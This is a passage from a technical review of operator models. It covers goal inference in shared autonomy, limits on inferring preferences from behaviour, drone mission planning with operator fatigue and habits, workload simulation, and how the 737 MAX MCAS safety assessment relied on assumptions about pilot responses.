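Suppose the operator moves a robot arm left at 10 centimetres per second, and the machine, which has inferred a target on the right, commands the same speed to the right. If α, the weight given to the machine's command, is 0.3, the arm moves left at 4 centimetres per second. If α is 0.7, it moves right at the same speed. This corrects the operator's slip if the machine has inferred the correct target, but otherwise the operator has to work against the machine.

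*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports a user study in which participants complained that one assistant "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. Eleven of the twelve preferred a new method, which they also rated better at inferring what they wanted. The twelfth preferred to steer without help.

A machine can limit the damage by helping less when it is less certain of the operator's goal. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) sets the level of help by the entropy of the machine's beliefs about the goal, which is highest when all goals are equally likely and zero when one is certain. This method outperformed two others on every objective measure. Those two set assistance by distance, which can pull the arm toward whatever object is nearby. But the entropy depends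 on β, the precision the machine assumes the operator has. In the example with two targets, the entropy after one turn is 0.84 bits if β is 1 and 0.28 bits if β is 3. A machine that overrates the operator's precision will therefore take more control, and take it sooner.

Cubuktepe and colleagues use a different rule that starts from safety requirements. They consider a person steering a powered wheelchair out of a room while a robot vacuum cleaner moves about at random. Their software learns how people typically steer in a simulator, then computes the smallest change to that behaviour that keeps the probability of meeting the requirements above a chosen level. It stays close to the person's commands because people generally prefer to keep control. The guarantee applies to the modelled behaviour, but an individual user may steer differently.

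### A mistake or a change of plan?

When an operator who has been heading for A turns toward B, the turn may be a slip or the first step of a new plan. To weigh these two explanations, a machine also needs an estimate of how often people change their minds. The table extends the earlier example. The machine starts with a probability of 1 that the goal is A, allows for a change of goal before each turn, and then observes one, two or three consecutive turns toward B.

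| Assumed β | Assumed chance of a switch before each turn | Probability that the goal is B after one turn | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 51% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 17% | 81% | 99% |
| 1 | 5% | 13% | 35% | 61% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |

After two identical turns, the probability the machine assigns to the operator having a new goal can be anywhere from 9% to 95%, depending on what its designers assumed. If they assumed a careless operator who rarely changes plan, the machine will treat a deliberate change as a run of mistakes and keep helping with the old goal. It may also treat an order as an error. If they assumed a precise operator, it will treat a slip as a new plan and help carry it out.

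When OFMspert cannot explain an action, it waits for more evidence. A system by Zurek and colleagues, described in *GUIDER* (2026), instead returns control to the user when none of its known intents explains the user's behaviour. This is a cautious choice, because the machine does not need to determine whether the user has made a mistake.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that cooks with a person and looks for changes in their goal, which may be any of up to 30 recipes. The robot keeps several candidate lists of past actions that could still be relevant, adds each new action to all of them, and checks them against known ways of making each dish. If someone preparing a salad picks up chocolate and no list fits any recipe, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then works out which earlier steps are still useful, starting with those common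 to many recipes. The robot found the new goal quickly and outperformed three other methods. However, its detection rule doesn't treat slips separately, so it would also infer a new goal if the cook picked up the chocolate by accident.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

More data would help in the example in the table above, because a real change of plan eventually shows in the person's behaviour. But this works only because the model already assumes that people tend to do what serves their goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's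 skill, biases and mistakes. The machine has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

They proved that this has no unique answer. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The table shows four explanations of an operator who always turns toward A.

| What the operator wants | How the operator chooses |
|---|---|
| To reach A | Picks the best action |
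| To avoid A | Picks the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | Turns toward A regardless |
| To make exactly these turns, for their own sake | Picks the best action at each moment |

All four predict the same turns. The Bayesian formula has the same ambiguity if β can be negative. A person who wants B and has a β of −3 turns toward A exactly as often as a person who wants A and has a β of 3. Watching the operator for longer does not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

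When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this method fails for inferring what a person wants from their behavior. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs to a program for a competent person who wants A turns it into a program for a perverse person who wants the opposite, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Explanations such as "turns toward A regardless" are among the simplest. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human biases is probably longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs. Their formal results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

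The result matters less for a machine that only has to predict the operator's next move, because all the explanations predict the same one. But they differ on what would help the operator. Speeding up the flight to A is useful under the first explanation and harmful under the second. If the machine assumes nothing about the operator's rationality, then whatever it does, there is some possible goal for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

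In practice, cockpit designers assume that pilots are trying to succeed. The helicopter's task network and the requirement that β be positive both rule out the perverse explanations in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules normative assumptions, because they define what counts as sensible behaviour and cannot be learned from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Operator models have difficulty with less extreme cases. If an operator flies past a target, a general presumption of competence does not establish whether the operator missed it or decided that it was not worth the fuel.

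### When the model of the person is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning is the recovery of a reward function from behaviour. If designers assume a form of rationality that is slightly wrong, their model is misspecified, meaning that its form does not match the process it is meant to describe. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which of these errors matter.

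One study assumed unlimited data and required the inferred goals to rank every possible course of action exactly as the true goals do. Under that requirement, a model that assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error, and the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β. If the inferred goals only need to have the same best courses of action as the true goals, the Boltzmann model works as long as people choose each action sometimes and the best action most often.

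The tolerance for a wrong β is consistent with the example of the two targets, where β changed the probability of A from 73% to 95%, because A was the more likely goal in both cases. With enough data, a wrong β changes how strong a preference appears but not the order of preferences. But an operator's machine has to act after a few turns, often before the goal changes again, so an error in β still matters.

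All the standard models infer goals unreliably if they are wrong about how the person weighs the future or how the world responds to the person's actions. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example of an error about how the person weighs the future. A short-sighted person in a simple grid world takes a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A machine that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much better. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. When the machine's model included the person's bias, some biases made goals easier to infer.

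A machine can also be wrong about which options the operator had. If a fault on the screen hides target B, a turn toward A is weak evidence that the operator prefers A. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite work by Freedman and others showing that errors about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic. They doubt that anyone can eliminate misspecification outside very narrow domains.

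Their requirement that the answer be exactly right is strict, and in 2022 they noted that a nearly correct model would presumably give nearly correct goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan examined this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They first show that when actions vary continuously, as with a joystick, a model can differ from the real person by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead to a very large error about the goal. But the proof relies on a contrived case in which the person's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

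Under a further condition, the news is better:

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The constant c is larger when the probability of each action responds more sharply to a change in the goal. Roughly, the condition is that as a goal becomes more valuable, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. Many natural biases meet the condition, though Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that does not. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be loose. If the person and the model discount the future at different rates, the bound contains a factor that reaches about 10,000 when both rates are close to 1% per step.

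They tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a machine that expects skilled flying can mistake where they crashed for where they meant to land. As the researchers changed the model from near-perfect play toward the way these people actually flew, the error in the machine's estimate of the pad's location shrank steadily. This is good evidence that better models of operators give better estimates of their goals, at least in a task with one unknown number. But the researchers assume that the data are enough to identify a unique goal, so their analysis does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann.

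### Asking, showing and combining evidence

An operator can often resolve the ambiguity in a few words. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes a system for taking apart electric car batteries in which the operator types an instruction in plain language. The software treats the instruction as the operator's intent and accepts only plans that satisfy it. Speech is not always practical, though. Ghose and colleagues give the example of a noisy building site where workers wear ear protection, and add that people may struggle to describe a complex goal.

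Questions also take time, so a machine needs a rule for when to ask. Suppose that a question takes one second of the operator's attention and that help with the wrong goal wastes ten. After one turn toward A, the expected loss from guessing is 2.7 seconds if the machine assumes β = 1, so it should ask, but only half a second if it assumes β = 3, which is less time than the question would take. A machine that overrates the operator will therefore skip questions that were worth asking.

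Showing the operator what the machine has inferred reduces this dependence, because the operator can correct errors that the machine has not detected. In *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, Funk and Miller argue from their experience with the helicopter that even perfect inference might not be good enough if the operator cannot see what was inferred. They imagine a driver who has just told a passenger that they need milk when the navigation system says to turn right. Unless the system indicates that the destination has changed, the driver cannot tell whether it is directing them to the shop or along the old route.

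Later experiments support them. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) had 25 people use a robot arm to shelve groceries and sort recycling, and varied only how the robot reported the goal it had inferred. With feedback, the robot's inferred goal matched the person's more closely and people made fewer corrections. Showing the probability of every candidate goal was not consistently better than marking the most likely one. About half of the participants liked the full display best for the simple shelving task, but about half preferred a single box around the inferred target for the more cluttered sorting task. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) reports that when goals changed partway through a task, assistance without such feedback did not reduce disagreement between person and robot, and in one scenario did worse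 than no assistance.

A machine can also act in a way that makes the operator's next move more informative. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), a survey, calls this active goal recognition and notes that it can identify goals that observation alone would not. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues does the steps that many recipes share, leaving the person to do the steps that only a few recipes need. The robot helps with the cooking while it infers the person's goal, but it also influences what the person does next.

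Combining several kinds of evidence can make up for the weakness of each. Suppose the drone operator turns toward A and says "A", and the machine assigns such statements a 90% chance of being right. Even at β = 1, the probability of A rises from 73% to 96% if errors in steering and speech are independent. But a statement is also behaviour, and using it as evidence requires assuming that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people report different values depending on the order of the questions.

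The assumed value of β matters most when the operator's words and actions conflict. If the operator says "B" but turns toward A, a machine that assumes β = 1 assigns B a probability of 77%, while one that assumes β = 3 assigns A a probability of 69%.

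## Predicting how the operator will affect the mission

Software can use estimates of an operator's condition and intentions to predict how a mission will go with that person involved. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review of planning for aerial and underwater vehicles, found that most studies ignore the operator's role and impact. The drone study by Feng and colleagues is a useful exception because its model is small enough to follow from start to finish.

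### The operator and the drone as one model

Feng and colleagues model the operator as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each possible next one. These probabilities depend only on the current state. Because fatigue builds up over time, the model stores the relevant history in the state itself, using a counter that rises by one with every sensor task, up to a threshold.

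At each surveillance point, the modelled operator has low or high workload with equal probability. The chance of capturing a good image is then

p(k) = p₀ if k < T, and p(k) = f × p₀ if k ≥ T

Here k is the number of tasks done so far, T is the number after which fatigue sets in, and f is the fraction of accuracy that remains. In the main example p₀ is 0.9 at low workload and 0.8 at high workload, T is 10 and f is 0.7, so after ten tasks the two accuracies fall to 0.63 and 0.56. A more skilled operator would have higher values of p₀. If the image is bad, the operator asks the drone to circle again. At three of the six points the operator also picks the next road, with probabilities that represent personal habits.

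The example models the drone as a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a Markov chain with choices added. In each state the software selects an action, and the action sets the probabilities of what happens next. According to *A Novel MDP Decomposition Framework for Scalable UAV Mission Planning* (2025), MDPs are a prominent tool in current drone planning, but conventional methods need extending to cope with larger problems. The drone's 63 states are the six points, eight angles of approach around each point and nine positions on the roads.

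The two models share the actions "loiter" and "fly", and the combined model makes them take those steps together. When the operator gets a bad image, for instance, the drone has to loiter. The combination has around 60,000 states, which is few for a program that can handle ten billion. The program looks for a rule that selects the best action in every state. If the aim is to finish quickly, the best rule satisfies

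V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

where V(s) is the expected time left from state s, c(s, a) is the time that action a takes, and the sum averages the time left over all the states s′ that might follow.

The same reasoning gives the number of attempts needed to get a good image. A fresh operator succeeds 85% of the time on average, so the expected number of attempts N is one, plus another N in the 15% of cases where the first attempt fails:

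N = 1 + 0.15 × N, so N = 1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18

After ten tasks the average accuracy is 59.5%, and N rises to 1 / 0.595, or about 1.68.

A loiter takes 10 time units and each stretch of road takes 60, so fatigue adds only about 5 time units per point, much less than a single wrong turn. Fatigue may not even set in, because the operator tires after ten attempts and needs about seven on average to get good images of all six points. This helps to explain why changing the fatigue settings affected the forecasts less than changing the operator's basic accuracy did, and why changing the operator's road preferences affected them most.

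### Time, risk and the operator's habits

Some roads cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. For a mission to three of the points, Feng and colleagues calculated how quickly the drone could finish for each level of exposure to these zones. With the fastest plan, the drone would take about 400 time units and enter restricted zones an average of 0.75 times per mission. Avoiding the zones altogether would take at least 1,040 time units.

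These two plans are the ends of a Pareto curve, which connects all the plans that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Between the two ends, avoiding one expected entry adds an average of about 850 time units to the mission. The curve shows what is possible with a given operator, but a commander has to judge whether the extra time is worthwhile. With a less accurate operator, the curve lies further towards long missions.

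Feng and colleagues also planned a mission for two imaginary operators with different habits, this time minimising only fuel. The first always avoids restricted zones when choosing a road. The best plan for this operator visits the far point first, returns to the start and then goes to the remaining point, using 8 units of fuel. The second tends to choose roads through the zones, so the best plan visits the points in the opposite order and lets the operator take the drone through a restricted zone, using only 5 units.

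The second operator's habit might come from poor training or from failing to recognise danger under a high workload. Because the objective measures only fuel use, the optimiser uses this weakness to save fuel. The operator model may be perfectly accurate, but the plan is still dangerous because the objective doesn't account for risk.

Feng and colleagues had no data from a real operator, so they invented numbers that fit the published trends. For example, one study they cite found that people's response rates in a watching task levelled off at 70–80% of their starting level, which fits a fatigue factor of 0.7. Such trends support the direction of the forecasts but not their size. Mathematical proof cannot make up for this because, as Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, provable guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual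 system.

### Planning for an operator who might do anything

Fixed probabilities for an operator's choices are hard to obtain. They also leave out a main reason for having an operator, who may redirect the drone because of something nobody modelled. Feng and colleagues therefore built a second version as a game between the drone's software and the operator. The software looks for the plan that does best against every possible sequence of operator choices, including the most damaging one. Feng and colleagues include damaging choices because they want a plan that holds whatever the operator does, not because they suppose that operators are hostile.

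Taken literally, this is too cautious. An operator with complete control at the junctions could send the drone round the same loop forever, so it would never visit all six points. The game therefore keeps one assumption about the operator's route choices, namely how often they let the software choose the road. A planner could measure this delegation rate in training or on past missions, and it does not depend on a particular map.

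The caution makes the mission slower. If the operator never delegates, the three-point mission has an expected time of about 3,500 time units, almost nine times as long as the fastest plan in the first version. The expected time falls quickly as the operator delegates more, and is no more than about 500 when the operator delegates at least 40% of choices.

A planner that knows something about the probabilities, but not their exact values, can assume a range. Suppose that from a junction, 60 time units of flying remain on the good road and 300 on the bad road.

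| What the planner assumes about the operator | Expected time to plan for |
|---|---|
| Takes the good road 75% of the time | 120 |
| Takes the good road between 60% and 90% of the time | 156 |
| Might take either road every time | 300 |

Feng and colleagues call such a range an admissible operating region. A wider region makes the plan slower but lets it work for more kinds of operator, or for one operator whose habits change. The method also shows where better data would be most useful. The planner finds the assumption that worsens the forecast most, studies how real operators behave at that junction, and narrows the region if the evidence allows. The plan's guarantee no longer holds if the operator behaves outside the region.

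### When the work changes the operator

The drone study treats the operator's workload as random. In its model, sending more images does not make the operator busier, so the planner can neither cause nor prevent an overload. Queueing models address this by treating the operator as a server, like a cashier with a line of customers, whose speed depends on how busy they have been.

*Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes one such model, developed by Ketan Savla and Emilio Frazzoli. In it, the time an operator takes to finish a task is the amount of work in the task multiplied by a factor that depends on the operator's utilisation when the software assigns it. Utilisation is roughly the share of recent time the operator has spent working. In models of this family, people usually work fastest at a moderate level of activity.

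Suppose an image arrives every 40 seconds, and the operator needs 30 seconds for each one when moderately busy but 45 when overworked. A moderately busy operator keeps up. After a burst of extra images, the same operator falls 5 seconds further behind with each new image, and the growing queue keeps them overworked. A planner therefore cannot predict from the arrival rate alone whether the operator will cope. If the software holds images back until the operator has recovered, the operator can return to 30 seconds per image. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) proves that a simple rule for releasing tasks keeps the queue under control at the highest arrival rate that any rule could handle. The paper describes its model as only "loosely inspired" by human performance, so the proof applies only to operators who behave as the model assumes.

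Later models give the operator more ways to respond. In *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022), the software recommends how carefully to examine each item, and the operator can skip some items to shorten the queue. This model forecasts what the operator will miss as well as how long the work will take. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) models the decision itself in more detail, as evidence that accumulates until the operator has enough to choose. Fatigue slows the accumulation by an amount calculated from the operator's sleep schedule, and the model also includes forgetting.

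Waiting time matters most when one person looks after several vehicles. Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The operator can serve three other drones while the first flies alone, so the limit is four. If the operator also needs 15 seconds to notice which drone needs help and understand its situation, each visit takes 45 seconds and the limit drops to three. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that predictions of how many drones a person can control must include the causes of these waits, because a vehicle left waiting could cause the system to fail.

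Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, also found in an experiment with 74 people that vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busier. Adding this relation to a simulation made its predictions more accurate, including those for different teams of vehicles.

### Forecasts built from people's behaviour

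Fitted models take their probabilities from records of people at work. One kind is the hidden Markov model, in which the modeller infers the operator's hidden state from a sequence of actions. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes one that predicts what a supervisor of unmanned vehicles will do next. It also describes an extension that represents how long the person stays in each state, which is important when events happen quickly.

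In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme predict the result of a whole mission. They had 64 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles, which collected objects from a building that would blow up after eight minutes. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles still inside at the end. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a US city on a map, a stand-in for identifying something in an image. Sixteen people had no extra help. The others had software that suggested cities, vehicles that chose their own destinations when idle, or both.

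The researchers built their model only from the logs of the sixteen people without help. They sorted each vehicle's situation into 22 states, such as waiting for a destination, and took four things from the logs:

- how a vehicle's state changes while the operator is attending to it
- how it changes while the operator is busy elsewhere
- how long the operator takes between one vehicle and the next
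- which vehicle the operator picks

To simulate a mission, the program draws a delay from the logs, then a choice of vehicle, then a record of what happened to a vehicle in that state at about that time in the mission. It repeats these steps until the eight minutes are up. Each forecast is the average of 5,000 simulated missions. The program has no variables for workload or situation awareness, but both have already affected the delays and choices in the logs.

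To predict the results of a design that nobody had used, the researchers edited the logs. A separate test had shown that the suggestions saved about five seconds per city, so they shortened those searches by that amount. For the self-directing vehicles, they cut each long idle period after 15 seconds and inserted a record of a vehicle setting off for its next object. With eight vehicles, the model predicted that city suggestions would raise the score by 26%, self-direction by 23%, and the two together by 59%. It still predicted a 36% gain from the combination with the penalty for losing an improved vehicle doubled, which could help someone decide whether to buy the upgrade.

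Most of the predictions matched what the other participants later did. The main exception was that teams with two self-directing vehicles lost more of them than the model had predicted. Crandall and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that people trusted the automation too much. The editing method could not have predicted this, because it changed the vehicles' behaviour but kept the operators' behaviour from the logs, which came from people who had never had self-directing vehicles.

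The logs also don't record why an operator pauses between vehicles. The operator may be deciding what to do next or deliberately watching the team's progress. The model counts both as switching time, since telling them apart would require knowing the operator's intentions.

### Simulating the tasks one by one

Task-network simulation starts with an analyst's list of all the operator's tasks. IMPRINT, a program funded by the US Army, is commonly used for this. The analyst gives each task a place in the sequence, a range of durations, and a rating for the demand it puts on each of seven channels, including vision, hearing, thought and speech. The program runs the mission many times and adds up the ratings of overlapping tasks. *Using Discrete-Event Simulation For Cognitive Workload Modeling And System Evaluation* applies it to an operator who looks for threats through remote ground and aerial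 vehicles.

Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, used IMPRINT to simulate a fighter pilot who also commands three drones against four enemy aircraft. The task times and probabilities came from recordings of nine former military pilots in a simulator. Directing a drone to intercept a target has a total workload rating of 11.3 and listening to a radio message has 9.6, so doing both at once adds up to 20.9. Andrews treats a total above 60 as overload. In one simulated mission, the total reached 61 when a radio message arrived while the pilot was flying, scanning the surroundings and assessing a target. The average was only about 42, so a planner who looked only at the average would have missed the overload.

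Andrews also compared three ways of commanding the drones.

| Kind of command | Time to give it (an input) | Enemy aircraft left, out of four (forecast) | Average workload (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, such as "turn left 45 degrees" | 40 seconds | 2.47 | 43.22 |
| Directing a manoeuvre, such as "intercept target 1" | 10 seconds | 1.78 | 42.73 |
| Setting a goal, such as "attack target 1" | 5 seconds | 1.42 | 42.15 |

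Commands that leave more to the drones produce better results in the simulation, while the pilot's average workload hardly changes. But the much shorter command times were an input to the simulation, and Andrews notes that the result assumes the automation directs the drones nearly as well as the pilot does. Because the model gives every pilot the same ability and speed, it cannot identify which pilots would struggle. It also includes no unexpected events, so its comparisons of designs apply to a typical pilot on an ordinary mission.

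### What a forecast tells a planner

These forecasts are most useful for comparing options under the same assumptions. A planner can check whether the extra waiting caused by a fourth drone would outweigh its benefit, or whether money is better spent on training or on a shorter route. An error that affects all the options equally may not change their ranking, even if every predicted time is wrong. The planner can also vary an uncertain number and see whether the preferred plan changes. In the drone study, the operator's choice of roads had the largest effect, so it would be sensible to vary that first.

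Whether operators should intervene more or less is much harder to learn from a forecast, because the modeller has often settled the answer beforehand. Wang and Kosowski (2019), in *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations*, reviewed simulations of people supervising military vehicles and found that the models assume intervention improves performance, apart from the workload it adds. There is some support for this from simulator trials of search missions. In some of the models, trust determines how often the operator intervenes, and it changes according to

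change in trust = (perceived capability − trust) / adjustment time

If trust is at 50%, the automation appears 80% capable and the adjustment time is ten minutes, trust starts to rise by 3 percentage points a minute. As trust rises, the simulated operator intervenes less, and the system loses whatever benefit the modeller assigned to those interventions.

The game version of the drone study assumes the opposite. Its operator chooses the worst road whenever they do not delegate, so more delegation always makes the mission faster. This result is not evidence that operators should delegate more, because it follows from the assumption. Feng and colleagues allowed free choices partly so that an operator could respond to unforeseen events, but they measure success by mission time and entries into restricted zones. If an operator diverted the drone to look at something important, the diversion would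 count only as a delay.

The evidence behind the fitted models is also narrow. Wang and Kosowski report that the publications they reviewed came essentially from one group at MIT, and that the parameters were specific to each case because researchers had fitted them to particular simulator trials. A planner with a different vehicle, interface or group of operators would have to refit them.

It is tempting to use the same models after a mission has gone badly, to work out whose fault it was. A forecast can show that the outcome would probably have been better with a more accurate operator. That is a statement about how sensitive the mission is to accuracy, and it would be true even if the operator had done nothing wrong. Chance alone produces many apparent failures. In the drone model, a fresh operator fails to get a good image at the first attempt 15% of the time, so on a mission to six points,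 at least one repeat is needed in 62% of cases:

1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.62

When a real mission goes worse than predicted, the cause may be poor performance by the operator or an inaccurate model of the operator. Crandall and colleagues could not tell from their results whether excessive trust explained the extra lost vehicles. Even if it did, the operators were responding to a feature the designers had given them.

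The drone's route through the restricted zone had several causes. The operator chose the road, the software chose an order of visits that led to that choice, and whoever set the objective included fuel use but not danger. Changing any of these might have kept the drone out of the zone. The model can calculate the effect of each change, but deciding who should have acted differently requires facts that are not in the model, such as what the operator could see, what training they had received and who had approved the objective.

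Planners also affect the operator's condition. If a schedule gives an operator an eleventh imaging task, the model has already lowered its estimate of their accuracy by 30%. The log would record a bad image as the operator's error, even though the schedule had made that error nearly three times as likely.

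## Testing an operator model against real people

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Their operator model was an assumption engineers made during design about how a crew would respond to a certain failure, and the safety assessment relied on that response. The aircraft did not estimate how busy, alert or confused their pilots were.

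### The pilots in the safety assessment

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counteract this. It operated when pilots flew by hand with the flaps retracted. If even one sensor showed, correctly or not, that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the nose down again five seconds later.

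Boeing therefore had to judge how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reviewed that judgment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It lists four assumptions:

- Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counteract it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
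- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models. They were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft.

Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a cause for the movement. In a real aircraft, a sensor that falsely reports a steep angle also sets off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and produces alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots could diagnose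 the stabilizer movement without having to deal with these other warnings at the same time.

Boeing classified the hazard as "major", a category for failures that may reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The two more severe categories are "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determines how reliable the equipment must be and what procedures and training the crew needs. Under the FAA's current guidance, for example, no single component failure may cause a catastrophic failure.

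The predicted crash rate can depend heavily on how crews are assumed to respond. Suppose a faulty sensor triggers the software once every million flight hours. If every crew recovers, there are no crashes, but if one crew in ten does not, there is a crash every ten million hours. That is 100 times the rate of one per billion hours that the FAA associates with catastrophic failures.

### What three crews did

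Three crews faced the failure. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. The stick shaker vibrated throughout the flight. After countering several nose-down movements, the captain disconnected the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists, trimmed by hand and landed.

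The next day's crew faced the same fault. They used the electric trim to counter more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did discuss the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. By then the aircraft was trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the data show two brief electric trim inputs, which implies that the trim was connected again. MCAS moved the nose down five seconds later.

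None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew's response. It stressed that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, which was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

### What the FAA has changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The FAA should have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, require the same for other US airliners, and tell foreign regulators about the problem. It should develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, then write them into its rules. It should also set standards for cockpit systems that show a crew which action matters most, then require such systems. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already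 concluded in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

The FAA approved a modified 737 MAX and new pilot training in November 2020. That year Congress also passed a law that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, requires the FAA to update its requirements and guidance on flight deck human factors. In August 2024 the FAA issued *System Safety Assessments*, a rule that standardises how manufacturers assess aircraft systems.

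The accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, deals more directly with assumptions about crews. Manufacturers should verify that the crew will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. They should work out what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and consider that the number of simultaneous failures may affect the crew's performance. They may not use crew action as a substitute for sound design.

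This would have made Boeing's assessment harder to justify, but much still depends on judgment. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If specialists judge that a failure is recognisable and the workload acceptable, the manufacturer may still assume that the crew will respond correctly. Simulator or flight tests "may" be needed in complex situations.

The FAA now also requires the boards that evaluate training for new airliners to include airline pilots of varying experience, from both US and foreign carriers (*Flying*, "FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations"). In interviews for *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA by Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), some board members welcomed airline pilots but thought foreign ones would make results harder to interpret, because the FAA does not control their training. Leaving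 foreign pilots out would make the results easier to interpret, but both of the crashed aircraft belonged to foreign airlines.

### Which people to test

A model that fits the people used to build it may fail on others, as the webcam classifier did. Likewise, a cockpit system that works for the test pilots who helped to develop it may fail with other pilots, because the test pilots know what it does and which failures to expect. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), guidance from an association of aircraft manufacturers, therefore recommends excluding them from these tests. The best participants are pilots who fly for airlines or other customers, some near the minimum experience for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000 hours. Their training should not emphasize a particular alert, or they may expect the failure.

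GAMA recommends three to five crews, in line with European guidance. That is enough to reveal a problem that affects most crews, but not to measure how often crews fail. If one crew in five would respond wrongly, the chance that all five crews in a test respond correctly is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of crews fail, a manufacturer would need to test about 300 crews and see no failures. This is one reason specialists' judgment remains so important in certification.

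Published response times are of limited help, because they depend so much on the situation. The table gives figures collected by Cardosi and colleagues.

| Situation | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| Alert that demands immediate action, in simulator studies of one aircraft | 8 to 11 seconds |
| Instruction from a collision-avoidance system, in an early simulator study | 1 to 7 seconds |
| Autopilot unexpectedly levels off during a descent, in a simulator | 18 seconds on average, for the 7 of 16 pilots who understood what had happened |
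| Loss of thrust after a bird strike | 35 seconds, a figure the NTSB assumed in its inquiry into the 2009 Hudson River ditching |

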